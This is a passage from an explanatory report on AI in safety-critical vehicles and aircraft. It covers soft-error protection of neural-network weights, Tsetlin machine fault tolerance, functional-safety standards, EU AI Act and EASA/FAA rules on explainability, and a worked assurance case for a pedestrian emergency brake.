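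The error rate, 100 wrong bits per megabit at the same time, is also far higher than normal. At the upset rate quoted earlier for 16-nanometre chips, cosmic rays and other particles would take more than 500,000 years to cause that many errors. Such rates might matter for experimental memories or for chips that run at very low voltage to save power, but not for an ordinary car.

### Protecting bits instead of weights

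Since most of the danger comes from a few bit positions, designers can protect those positions in every weight. Triplicating bit 30 alone takes two extra bits per 32-bit weight, an overhead of 6.25%. If every weight in a network is below 2 in magnitude, bit 30 is always 0, and the chip could force it to 0 without storing extra bits.

In *Memory efficient soft error mitigation for CNN accelerators exploiting nonmonotonic bit sensitivity*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran more than 150,000 fault-injection trials and found that bits 31, 30, 26, 25 and 24 were the most sensitive. The gap at bits 29 to 27 probably has the same cause as Hong and colleagues' result. Those bits are already 1 in most weights, so a flip shrinks the weight, while bits 26 to 24 are often 0, and a flip can multiply the weight by as much as 256. Triplicating the five sensitive bits adds ten bits to each 32-bit weight,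 or 31.25% more memory. A second version stores the copies in bits that hardly matter and needs no extra memory.

In *Weight Bit Sensitivity Analysis and FPRH-Based Hardening Strategy for CNN Accelerators*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested object detection, a task closer to pedestrian braking. Flips in the high exponent bits again caused most of the damage. Triplicating some fixed bits and duplicating others improved the detection score by about 7% and slowed the network by only 0.5%.

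Ko and colleagues protect the size of each number rather than its exact bits. Their memory stores a short code for the range each value belongs in. If a fault pushes a value out of its range, the memory replaces it with a typical value from that range. It leaves smaller errors uncorrected. The codes fit in the space that graphics memories already reserve for error correction, and the method does not require ranking the weights.

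### Where explanation scores may work better

The numbers in 8-bit networks have no exponent, so the argument about bit 30 doesn't apply to them. Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Low-Precision DNNs using Explainable AI*, had already used explanation scores for networks with 8-bit or smaller numbers. According to Soroush and colleagues, the scores came from DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's output with its output for a reference input. Sabih and colleagues protected the important weight bits with an error-correcting code and triplicated the important neuron outputs. They report better results than earlier selective protection methods.

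When weights are whole numbers, a weight's contribution is still an imperfect guide to the effect of a bit flip. Flipping a bit changes a neuron's total by the input times the value of that bit, whatever the weight was. A weight of 0 with an input of 3 contributes nothing and so has no relevance, but flipping its second-highest bit adds 3 × 64 = 192 to the total. A good score for 8-bit weights therefore has to include the input's strength and the bit's position as well as the current contribution.

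LRP scores also depend on the images used to calculate them, a problem for which Soroush and colleagues criticise other methods. If the two neurons in the example had outputs of 1 and 4 instead of 4 and 1, the relevances would be 0.2 and 1.6, and the ranking would reverse. A designer who scored a pedestrian detector on daylight images might fail to protect the weights that matter at night.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, found that with the same number of random faults, some input images were extremely sensitive to errors and others hardly at all. They trained a small extra network to predict which images and layers need strong protection, which cut the computing overhead by an average of 42% compared with a fixed ranking.

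### Competing ways to rank

*Safe-NEureka* describes a method that predates Soroush and colleagues' work. It combined LRP with a related technique to rank neurons, then ran the critical ones on protected circuits. Schmedding and colleagues use a different shortcut, the Taylor criterion, which estimates how much a network's performance would change without a given weight. The criterion comes from pruning and is similar to relevance. They tested their protection with random flips at any bit position, which makes their claim of higher resilience than earlier methods more convincing.

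The most direct alternative is to measure the damage that faults cause. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) rank the bits of the weights by sensitivity and triplicate only the most sensitive weights. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) ranks whole layers by injecting seven kinds of fault, including flips in the lowest bits, flips in the sign bit and bursts of errors. The most vulnerable layers were in different places in different networks, so a layer's depth alone is a poor guide to its vulnerability. *SANAI* (2026) also ranks layers by measured loss of accuracy. For attacks on language models, it instead uses the gradient (how strongly the output reacts to a weight) multiplied by the weight, because ranking by size misses some small but important layers.

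Fault injection is also getting faster. For one small image classifier, *TreeFI* (2026) needed 79,426 injections and an hour and a half to assess faults in the weights, while standard statistical sampling took 753,050 injections and over 14 hours. The two sets of results differed by much less than one percentage point. Faster injection reduces the main advantage of explanation scores, which is their speed.

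LRP's role here requires no human understanding. AlexNet's top 1% is a list of about 600,000 weights, which one program calculates and another uses to decide what to copy. Nobody would learn from this list how the network recognises a digit. By the definition in the section on explaining models and chips, the list is not an explanation until it helps someone understand something. Engineers should judge it like any other ranking, by injecting realistic faults and comparing the accuracy that remains.

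### A classifier made of voting rules

The Tsetlin machine, which Granmo (2018) introduced in *The Tsetlin Machine*, is closer to what people usually mean by an explainable model. It uses logical rules instead of weighted sums. Each input is a set of true-or-false values, and the machine also receives the opposite of each value. *Learning automata based energy-efficient AI hardware design for IoT applications* (Wheeldon, Shafik and colleagues, 2020) describes how a chip does this.

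Each rule, called a clause, joins some of these digits with AND, for example "x AND NOT y". Within a clause, each digit has an automaton, a counter that includes the digit when the count is in the upper half of its range. During training, rewards move the counter away from the middle and penalties move it towards the middle, where the digit can be added or removed. Half of the clauses vote for a class and half vote against it. With a single class, the answer is yes if the votes for it at least equal the votes against it.

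In XOR, a standard small test for this kind of machine, the correct answer is yes only if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Four clauses are enough, and anyone can check them by hand. "x AND NOT y" and "NOT x AND y" vote for yes, while "x AND y" and "NOT x AND NOT y" vote against it.

### One stuck bit

Shafik, Wheeldon and Yakovlev (2020), in *Explainability and Dependability Analysis of Learning Automata based AI Hardware*, simulated such a machine with four clauses and gave each automaton six states, stored in three bits. They fixed the lowest bit of one automaton at 1 throughout training. When a penalty should have moved it from state 3 (011) to state 4 (100), the register read 101, or state 5. The automaton could reach only states 1, 3 and 5, and two of these mean "exclude". It ended up excluding "NOT x", a digit that the fault-free machine had included.

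The highest accuracy the machine could reach was 75%. The rules make it easy to see how one missing digit can have this effect. Suppose "NOT x AND y" has shrunk to "y" and the other three clauses are correct:

| x | y | Correct answer | Votes without the fault | Votes with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | −1 | 0, which counts as yes |

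The machine is wrong for one of the four possible inputs. A second "x AND y" clause voting against would bring the last total back to −1 and correct the answer. In the simulations, using eight or more clauses restored 100% accuracy, whichever of the three bits was stuck. With four clauses, giving each automaton eight states instead of six also restored 100% accuracy when the lowest bit was stuck.

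Shafik and colleagues compare the extra clauses to traditional fault tolerance, where spare hardware and a majority vote hide a fault. But here the system learns during training how to use the spares, so they don't have to be exact copies.

### What four inputs can prove

The simulation shows that a Tsetlin machine can learn to compensate for a stuck bit. The test covers all four possible XOR inputs, so it does not measure how a machine handles inputs it has never seen. The researchers put one fault in one automaton and left the clauses and the vote counter intact. They did not run the same test on a neural network, which might also learn to compensate for a fault if it has spare neurons.

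The timing of a fault matters, especially in a car, because the machine can adapt to a fault only while it is still learning. Once training ends, the machine uses only each automaton's decision to include or exclude. A stuck low bit in the counter no longer matters, but a fault in the stored decision changes the rule, and the machine can't retrain around it. *An FPGA Architecture for Online Learning using the Tsetlin Machine* (2023) tests this by forcing 20% of the automata to 0 after some training, with and without further learning. Continued learning can change one clause to cancel out a faulty one, but it requires correct answers, which a braking system on the road rarely receives.

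Later writers have claimed more from the XOR result than it supports. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* (2021) describes the approach as "inherently fault-tolerant, completely masking stuck-at faults". In *Energy-frugal and Interpretable AI Hardware Design using Learning Automata*, Shafik, Rahman and colleagues (2023) again tested faults on XOR. Their results for larger tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and diagnosing breast cancer, came from machines without faults.

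The evidence is better for a related design, networks built from small lookup tables. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks remained accurate at bit-flip rates where ordinary floating-point networks failed. A flipped bit in a table affects only the inputs that look up that entry, and the wrong output can't be larger than 1. Bacellar and colleagues attribute the tolerance to low-precision numbers, few connections, bounded outputs and few layers. None of these properties is the same as readability. A Tsetlin machine's simple logic and bounded votes could make it both easier to read and less sensitive to faults, without either advantage causing the other.

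### From XOR to photographs

Tsetlin hardware now does far more than XOR, mainly because it uses so little energy. *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (2025) presents a chip that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes with 128 clauses. It classifies 60,300 images a second and uses 8.6 billionths of a joule for each. *A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (2025) describes a smaller design for bendable chips, with a 64-bit input. *torchtsetlin* (2026) cites another chip that recognises spoken keywords on less than 17 millionths of a watt.

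Colour photographs are much harder for Tsetlin machines to classify. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 82.8% for a Tsetlin model on CIFAR-10, and 60% to 70% for a single machine of the type suited to images. Hong and colleagues' VGG16, an ordinary neural network, reached 91.3% on the same dataset in 2019. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels and show one object each, so a Tsetlin pedestrian detector for cars is still a long way off.

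Larger machines are also much harder to read. The 2025 experiments used 2,000 clauses for each of ten classes, and a clause could include dozens of digits. Each digit indicates something like whether one pixel's red value is above a certain level. An engineer can read any one of these 20,000 clauses, but would struggle to predict their combined vote on a new photograph.

Readable rules help an engineer understand a fault. On XOR, an engineer who sees "y" where the rule should be "NOT x AND y" can predict which input the machine will get wrong, which is hardly possible from a damaged weight in a neural network. With 20,000 clauses, a program would first have to find the damaged rule by comparing the stored bits with a good copy. The engineer could then read what the rule has lost, but would have to run the machine on test images to find out whether the other rules' votes make up for the loss.

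## What standards and regulators require

A carmaker that wants to sell the pedestrian brake has to convince people outside the company, including the authority that approves the vehicle and often an independent assessor. Some of their demands come from laws, but many more come from standards, which companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. As of December 2026, several of the most relevant documents are still drafts.

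| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety-related electronics in general | Published | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published January 2024 | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, in three parts | In preparation | Voluntary once published |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Published 2018, listed for revision | Voluntary |
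| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Voluntary |
| NPA 2025-07 | AI in European aviation | Proposal, comments closed March 2026 | None yet |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | AI in European aviation | Draft, comments closed August 2026 | Guidance |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft systems | Draft, due December 31, 2026 | Voluntary once published |
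| FAA roadmap | AI in US aviation | First version, 2024 | Plan of work |
| EU AI Act | AI in general | In force, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Law |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions, and the brake could involve all three. AI can carry out the safety function itself, as the pedestrian detector does. A conventional function can keep AI-controlled equipment safe, as a few lines of radar code do when they stop the car from braking on an empty road. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function.

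TS 22440 covers the same subject, but a technical specification can contain requirements, and ISO/IEC titled its first part "Requirements". An assessor could check a product against those requirements. The third part will contain examples, and the comment period on its draft closed on April 11, 2026.

### No failure rate for what the network learned

IEC 61508 limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. A function that works continuously must have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour at safety integrity level 1, the lowest, and fewer than 10⁻⁸ at level 4, the highest. For a function that rarely has to act, the limits run from one failure in ten demands at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

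These limits apply to random hardware failures, as do the ISO 26262 targets described in the section on hardware faults. A gap in the training data is a different kind of fault, which both standards call systematic. Every car with the same network will make the same mistake on the same image. The standards deal with systematic faults by prescribing development and review methods, which become stricter at higher levels. They set no limit on the rate of these faults.

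Aviation has a similar division. A large aircraft's systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion flight hours, but for the software, engineers follow stricter development procedures instead of trying to demonstrate such a rate.

These standards therefore set no limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss. Under ISO 21448, which covers performance limitations, developers set and justify their own acceptance criteria. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they derive requirements for each AI system separately, so they can choose limits like SMIRK's 7%.

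The prescribed methods, such as code review, don't fit a learned detector well. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults and advises against using it at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

### How the AI Act reaches a car

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include AI-based safety components of products, with robot-assisted surgery as an example. Three articles of the 2024 text matter most here:

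- Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to describe the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, give information that helps explain its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.
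- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The provider has to declare the accuracy in the instructions, but the article sets no minimum.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to explain the system to the deployer. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity, so the term covers a taxi company but not a private driver. An injured pedestrian has no right to an explanation under the Act either, because Article 86 gives that right only to people affected by certain decisions involving systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring software, and car brakes are not listed.

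The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, the high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. ERTICO names vehicle safety components as an example of the second group.

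For cars, that is true only indirectly. Cars, trains and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Articles 13 to 15 are not among them. The Act amends each sector's laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in that sector. According to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, these changes (Articles 102 to 110) have applied since July 27, 2026.

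"Take into account" is weaker than "adopt". Article 13 does not bind carmakers directly, so what they must explain about a pedestrian braking system, and to whom, will depend on how the vehicle rules incorporate the requirements.

Forklift trucks with a similar brake have just moved to the same section, along with other machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, together with the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These additions should apply by August 2, 2028. This instruction is firmer than the one for cars because it specifies which requirements the machinery rules must include.

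The 2026 amendments also clarified what a safety component is. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the term covers components intended to prevent or mitigate risks, and ERTICO adds that it excludes systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance. An emergency brake seems to qualify because its purpose is to prevent harm. But a manufacturer might describe a braking feature as "driver assistance", so the boundary could cause disputes.

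Steptoe notes that some product laws let manufacturers check their own products against harmonised standards, and that including a high-risk AI component does not by itself remove this option. The manufacturer may then be the only one to examine its explanations before the product goes on sale.

### EASA and the FAA on explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 to 15. It published them for comment on November 10, 2025, in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency on one aim of the proposal, which is to support AI that is "both technically reliable and operationally understandable".

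EASA's proposal doesn't bind anyone yet. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until then, applicants have EASA's concept papers, which are guidance.

EASA (2026) summarised its approach in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the human user:

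| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists people who make the decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that an AI's authority and its safety impact will both determine how much assurance it needs.

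If this scheme applied to cars, the pedestrian brake would be hard to classify, but level 3 seems more accurate than level 2. Although a driver can override many braking systems, which suggests level 2, the driver in the running example has about two seconds, and EASA warns in its paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If the brake is level 3, an explanation for the driver would contribute little to safety at the moment of braking.

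EASA describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. This description is close to Chazette and colleagues' definition because it specifies who needs to understand the system, which aspects they need to understand and in what context, but it includes no test of whether they do understand.

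EASA's earlier *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* separates explanations that engineers and investigators use for development and analysis after operations from those that pilots or controllers use at work. Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems* argued that regulators need explanations too, and EASA's 2026 summary explicitly names authorities as an audience.

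The US regulator, the FAA, takes a different approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. None of the roadmap's seven guiding principles is about explainability. The principles include working within existing aviation rules, proceeding step by step, using industry standards, and distinguishing systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in operation. Another is to avoid personification, which means treating AI as a tool and not describing it as if it were a person.

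EASA treats explainability as a separate theme, alongside assurance and human factors, and asks who needs which information. The FAA puts safety assurance first, so an applicant would probably have to show that an explanation contributes to it. EASA also assesses ethics, and Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, link the agency's objectives on matters such as bias and loss of skills to the AI Act. The FAA's principles include no comparable ethics assessment.

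In practice the difference may shrink, because industry is writing a single standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is developing it. When the committee presented SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) at an FAA meeting in August 2025, it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists December 31, 2026, as the publication date, with examples of use to follow in mid-2027.

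EUROCAE's page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. That description is misleading for a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The FAA's distinction between learned and learning systems describes the problem better.

EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper in June. The draft extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At level 3, people would have to receive most explanations before or after the flight.

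### When a heat map needs checking

Under EASA's paper, an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk.

The same rule would work well for programs that produce explanations. If the team uses a heat map only to choose which encounters to stage, the tests check what the map suggested. If the team instead cites the map in its safety case as evidence that the detector recognises people correctly, the assessor is relying on the program that drew it, and the developer should have to show that the program's maps are faithful.

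### SAFEXPLAIN

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN aimed to build explanations into the development of safety-critical AI. HiPEAC's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* describes the project as a collaboration of three research centres, with case studies in cars, space and railways. The project sought deep-learning systems that engineers can trace end to end and that meet functional safety requirements without losing performance. It planned to develop new ways to explain whether a prediction can be trusted and new strategies for proving that the systems operate correctly.

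The project described in HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* works from the top down by providing a framework for managing safety and a software architecture that can contain AI, and from the bottom up by developing AI components and adapting them to that architecture. It includes explanations from the outset and throughout development and deployment, which it calls explainability by design.

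For the pedestrian brake, the team could start before training by searching the data for groups that rarely appear, such as people wearing reflective strips. During training, heat maps could show the detector relying on a shortcut, like the watermark on the horse photographs. Before release, the team could explain the detector's remaining misses to an assessor. On the road, another component could check whether each detection is reliable.

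That last component is really a runtime monitor, which can flag a doubtful detection without showing why it is doubtful. A project that develops both monitors and explanations should report them separately, because a good monitor could make an unfaithful heat map look useful.

The three fields also need explanations at different times. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² takes 28 seconds and almost 400 metres to stop. The brake has to act long before anyone could study an explanation, but a supervisor might use those 28 seconds to warn people further along the line. An emergency stop in a car leaves hardly any time for an explanation. An uncrewed spacecraft has nobody on board to read one, so its explanations have to be in the data it sends back.

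HiPEAC's two descriptions cover aims and methods but give no measurements. An outside assessor would want to know how many faults the explanations revealed in each case, and whether ordinary testing would have found them anyway.

By contrast, the SafeTRANS roadmap puts safety before explainability. It starts with ways to build safety into a system and to verify it. Explainability then "assumes system safety" and adds an account of what the system does or advises. On this view, an explanation can support a safety case but isn't sufficient for one, which is consistent with the evidence on heat maps.

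### An assurance case for the pedestrian brake

An assurance case for the brake shows where explanations could fit and where the argument is weakest. Suppose the top claim is that, on rural roads in clear daylight, the brake fails to act in no more than one in 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian in the car's path. If, as assumed earlier, such an encounter happens once every 1,000 hours, this limit equals 10⁻⁸ failures an hour.

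Unlike SMIRK, this brake has a radar channel that can stop the car by itself. Light and rain sensors switch the system off outside its permitted conditions and tell the driver. The top claim then depends on four smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Use of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: a harmful chip fault is hardly ever present during an encounter | Fault injection, calculated failure rates, a self-test at every start | A log of detected faults helps investigators after a crash |
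| Learned function: the detector misses at most one encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss, and a record that the tested network is the installed one | Heat maps and counterfactuals suggest which encounters to stage |
| Monitor: the radar catches at least 99% of the encounters the detector misses | Tests of the radar on those encounters | Reasons for the misses suggest conditions in which to test the radar |
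| Operating conditions: the system works only in clear daylight on rural roads | Tests of the light and rain sensors and of the map data | The manual and dashboard tell drivers about the limits |

The hardware claim depends heavily on the self-test. Suppose harmful faults get past the chip's protections at 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ an hour. If each one stayed unnoticed for the rest of a car's 10,000 hours on the road, the average chance of a fault being present at an encounter would be

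10⁻⁸ × 10,000 / 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

That is five times the failure probability the top claim allows for the whole system. A self-test before every one-hour trip reduces the probability to 5 × 10⁻⁹, if the test can find the fault. This leaves almost all of the allowed failure probability for the detector and the radar.

The team can test the claim about the detector on a test track, where 3,000 encounters would take 250 hours at one every five minutes. The encounters must resemble those on real rural roads, so the team also needs data on how people there dress, walk and step into the road.

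If the detector misses one encounter in 1,000 and the radar catches 99% of those, both fail in one encounter in 100,000, as the top claim requires. The 99% figure also needs evidence, and showing it with 95% confidence takes about 300 encounters that the detector misses and the radar catches. Producing that many misses takes about 300,000 encounters, or almost three years on the track. Testing the top claim directly would take the same number. A better detector would lengthen the test, because it would produce fewer misses on which to test the radar.

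This makes the radar's coverage the weakest point. Explanations can help test it, because a team that knows why the detector misses people can cause misses on purpose. If reflective strips cause the detector to miss half the time, 600 encounters with a dummy wearing them produce the 300 misses in 50 hours. But the result applies only to people wearing strips. The radar might detect all of them and still miss a child partly hidden by a wall.

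The team could repeat the test for every known cause of misses. If the radar detected everyone in those tests, but the known causes accounted for only 90% of the misses on real roads, the team would have shown about 90% coverage. To show 99% coverage, the team would need to show that the known causes account for 99% of the misses, which takes another 300 misses from ordinary encounters.

An assessor could accept a physical argument in place of some of the missing data, since radar and cameras respond to different properties of a pedestrian. The rest may have to come from cars already sold. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have about 300,000 such encounters, so one year of records could be enough. If the radar's coverage turned out to be 90% instead of 99%, the brake would have failed to act in about 30 of those encounters instead of 3. Regulators who allow such a release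 need to receive the records quickly and be able to stop sales. SafeTRANS reports that planned international rules on automated driving provide for this kind of exchange between manufacturers and authorities, modelled on civil aviation.

The operating conditions need the same care. In another of SafeTRANS's examples, an automated system may drive only on motorway sections without construction work. It has to recognise a construction site early enough for the driver to take over safely, so the sensor that detects construction sites becomes part of the safety case. For the brake, a light sensor that switches the system off at dusk needs a tested threshold, and drivers need to know that the system is off after dark.

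A complete case would need a second branch for needless braking, since a false radar alarm can stop this car.

### Clauses nobody can fail

Requirements for explanations can be criticised as too vague to test. The AI Act uses the phrase "sufficiently transparent", and EASA asks for a level of explanation that is "fit for" the context. One carmaker might supply a single sentence about darkness and another fifty pages of heat maps, and each could argue that it had complied. An assessor who rejected either explanation would struggle to name the criterion it had failed.

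ISO/IEC's 2025 specification on explainability offers some help by matching methods to the aims of different groups, including industry, policy makers and end users. But it is guidance, and choosing a suitable method doesn't show that the resulting explanation works.

A contract or regulation could be more precise by testing the people an explanation is meant for. For drivers, it might read: "After five minutes with the manual, at least 95 of 100 new owners shall correctly state whether the brake works at night." For developers, it could require that people who have studied the explanations predict the detector's misses on new images better than people who haven't. An explanation can clearly fail either test. Neither test would show that the brake is safe, so safety has to be a separate requirement.

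Others object that removing these requirements would leave assessors with too little to examine. In *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, Neophytides (2026), writing with a researcher from Boeing in Spain, considers technical performance insufficient without explainability and traceability. The guidelines also call for measures of uncertainty, representative data and a conventional fallback, all of which are easier to test.

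Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI brake does not engage when a colleague of the driver steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record they could use to establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk category.

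A record of the event would supply much of what the forklift driver lacks. If the truck had stored the camera image, the detector's score and the brake command, an investigator could tell whether the colleague was in the image, whether the detector registered a person and whether the brake received the signal. Only a fault in the training data would require an explanation of the network. A rule requiring such a record is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the data are there.

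The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) proposes something similar for aircraft. Systems would record the information they received, the alternatives they considered and the reasons for their choice. Recording the information and alternatives is practical for a system that compares routes explicitly, but reasons are much harder to record for a neural network, which may not compute anything that corresponds to one.

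The machinery rules due by August 2028 should extend the AI Act's logging requirements to forklifts. Until those rules apply, manufacturers may rely on the Act's harmonised standards, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. For now, the driver largely depends on what the manufacturer decided to record.
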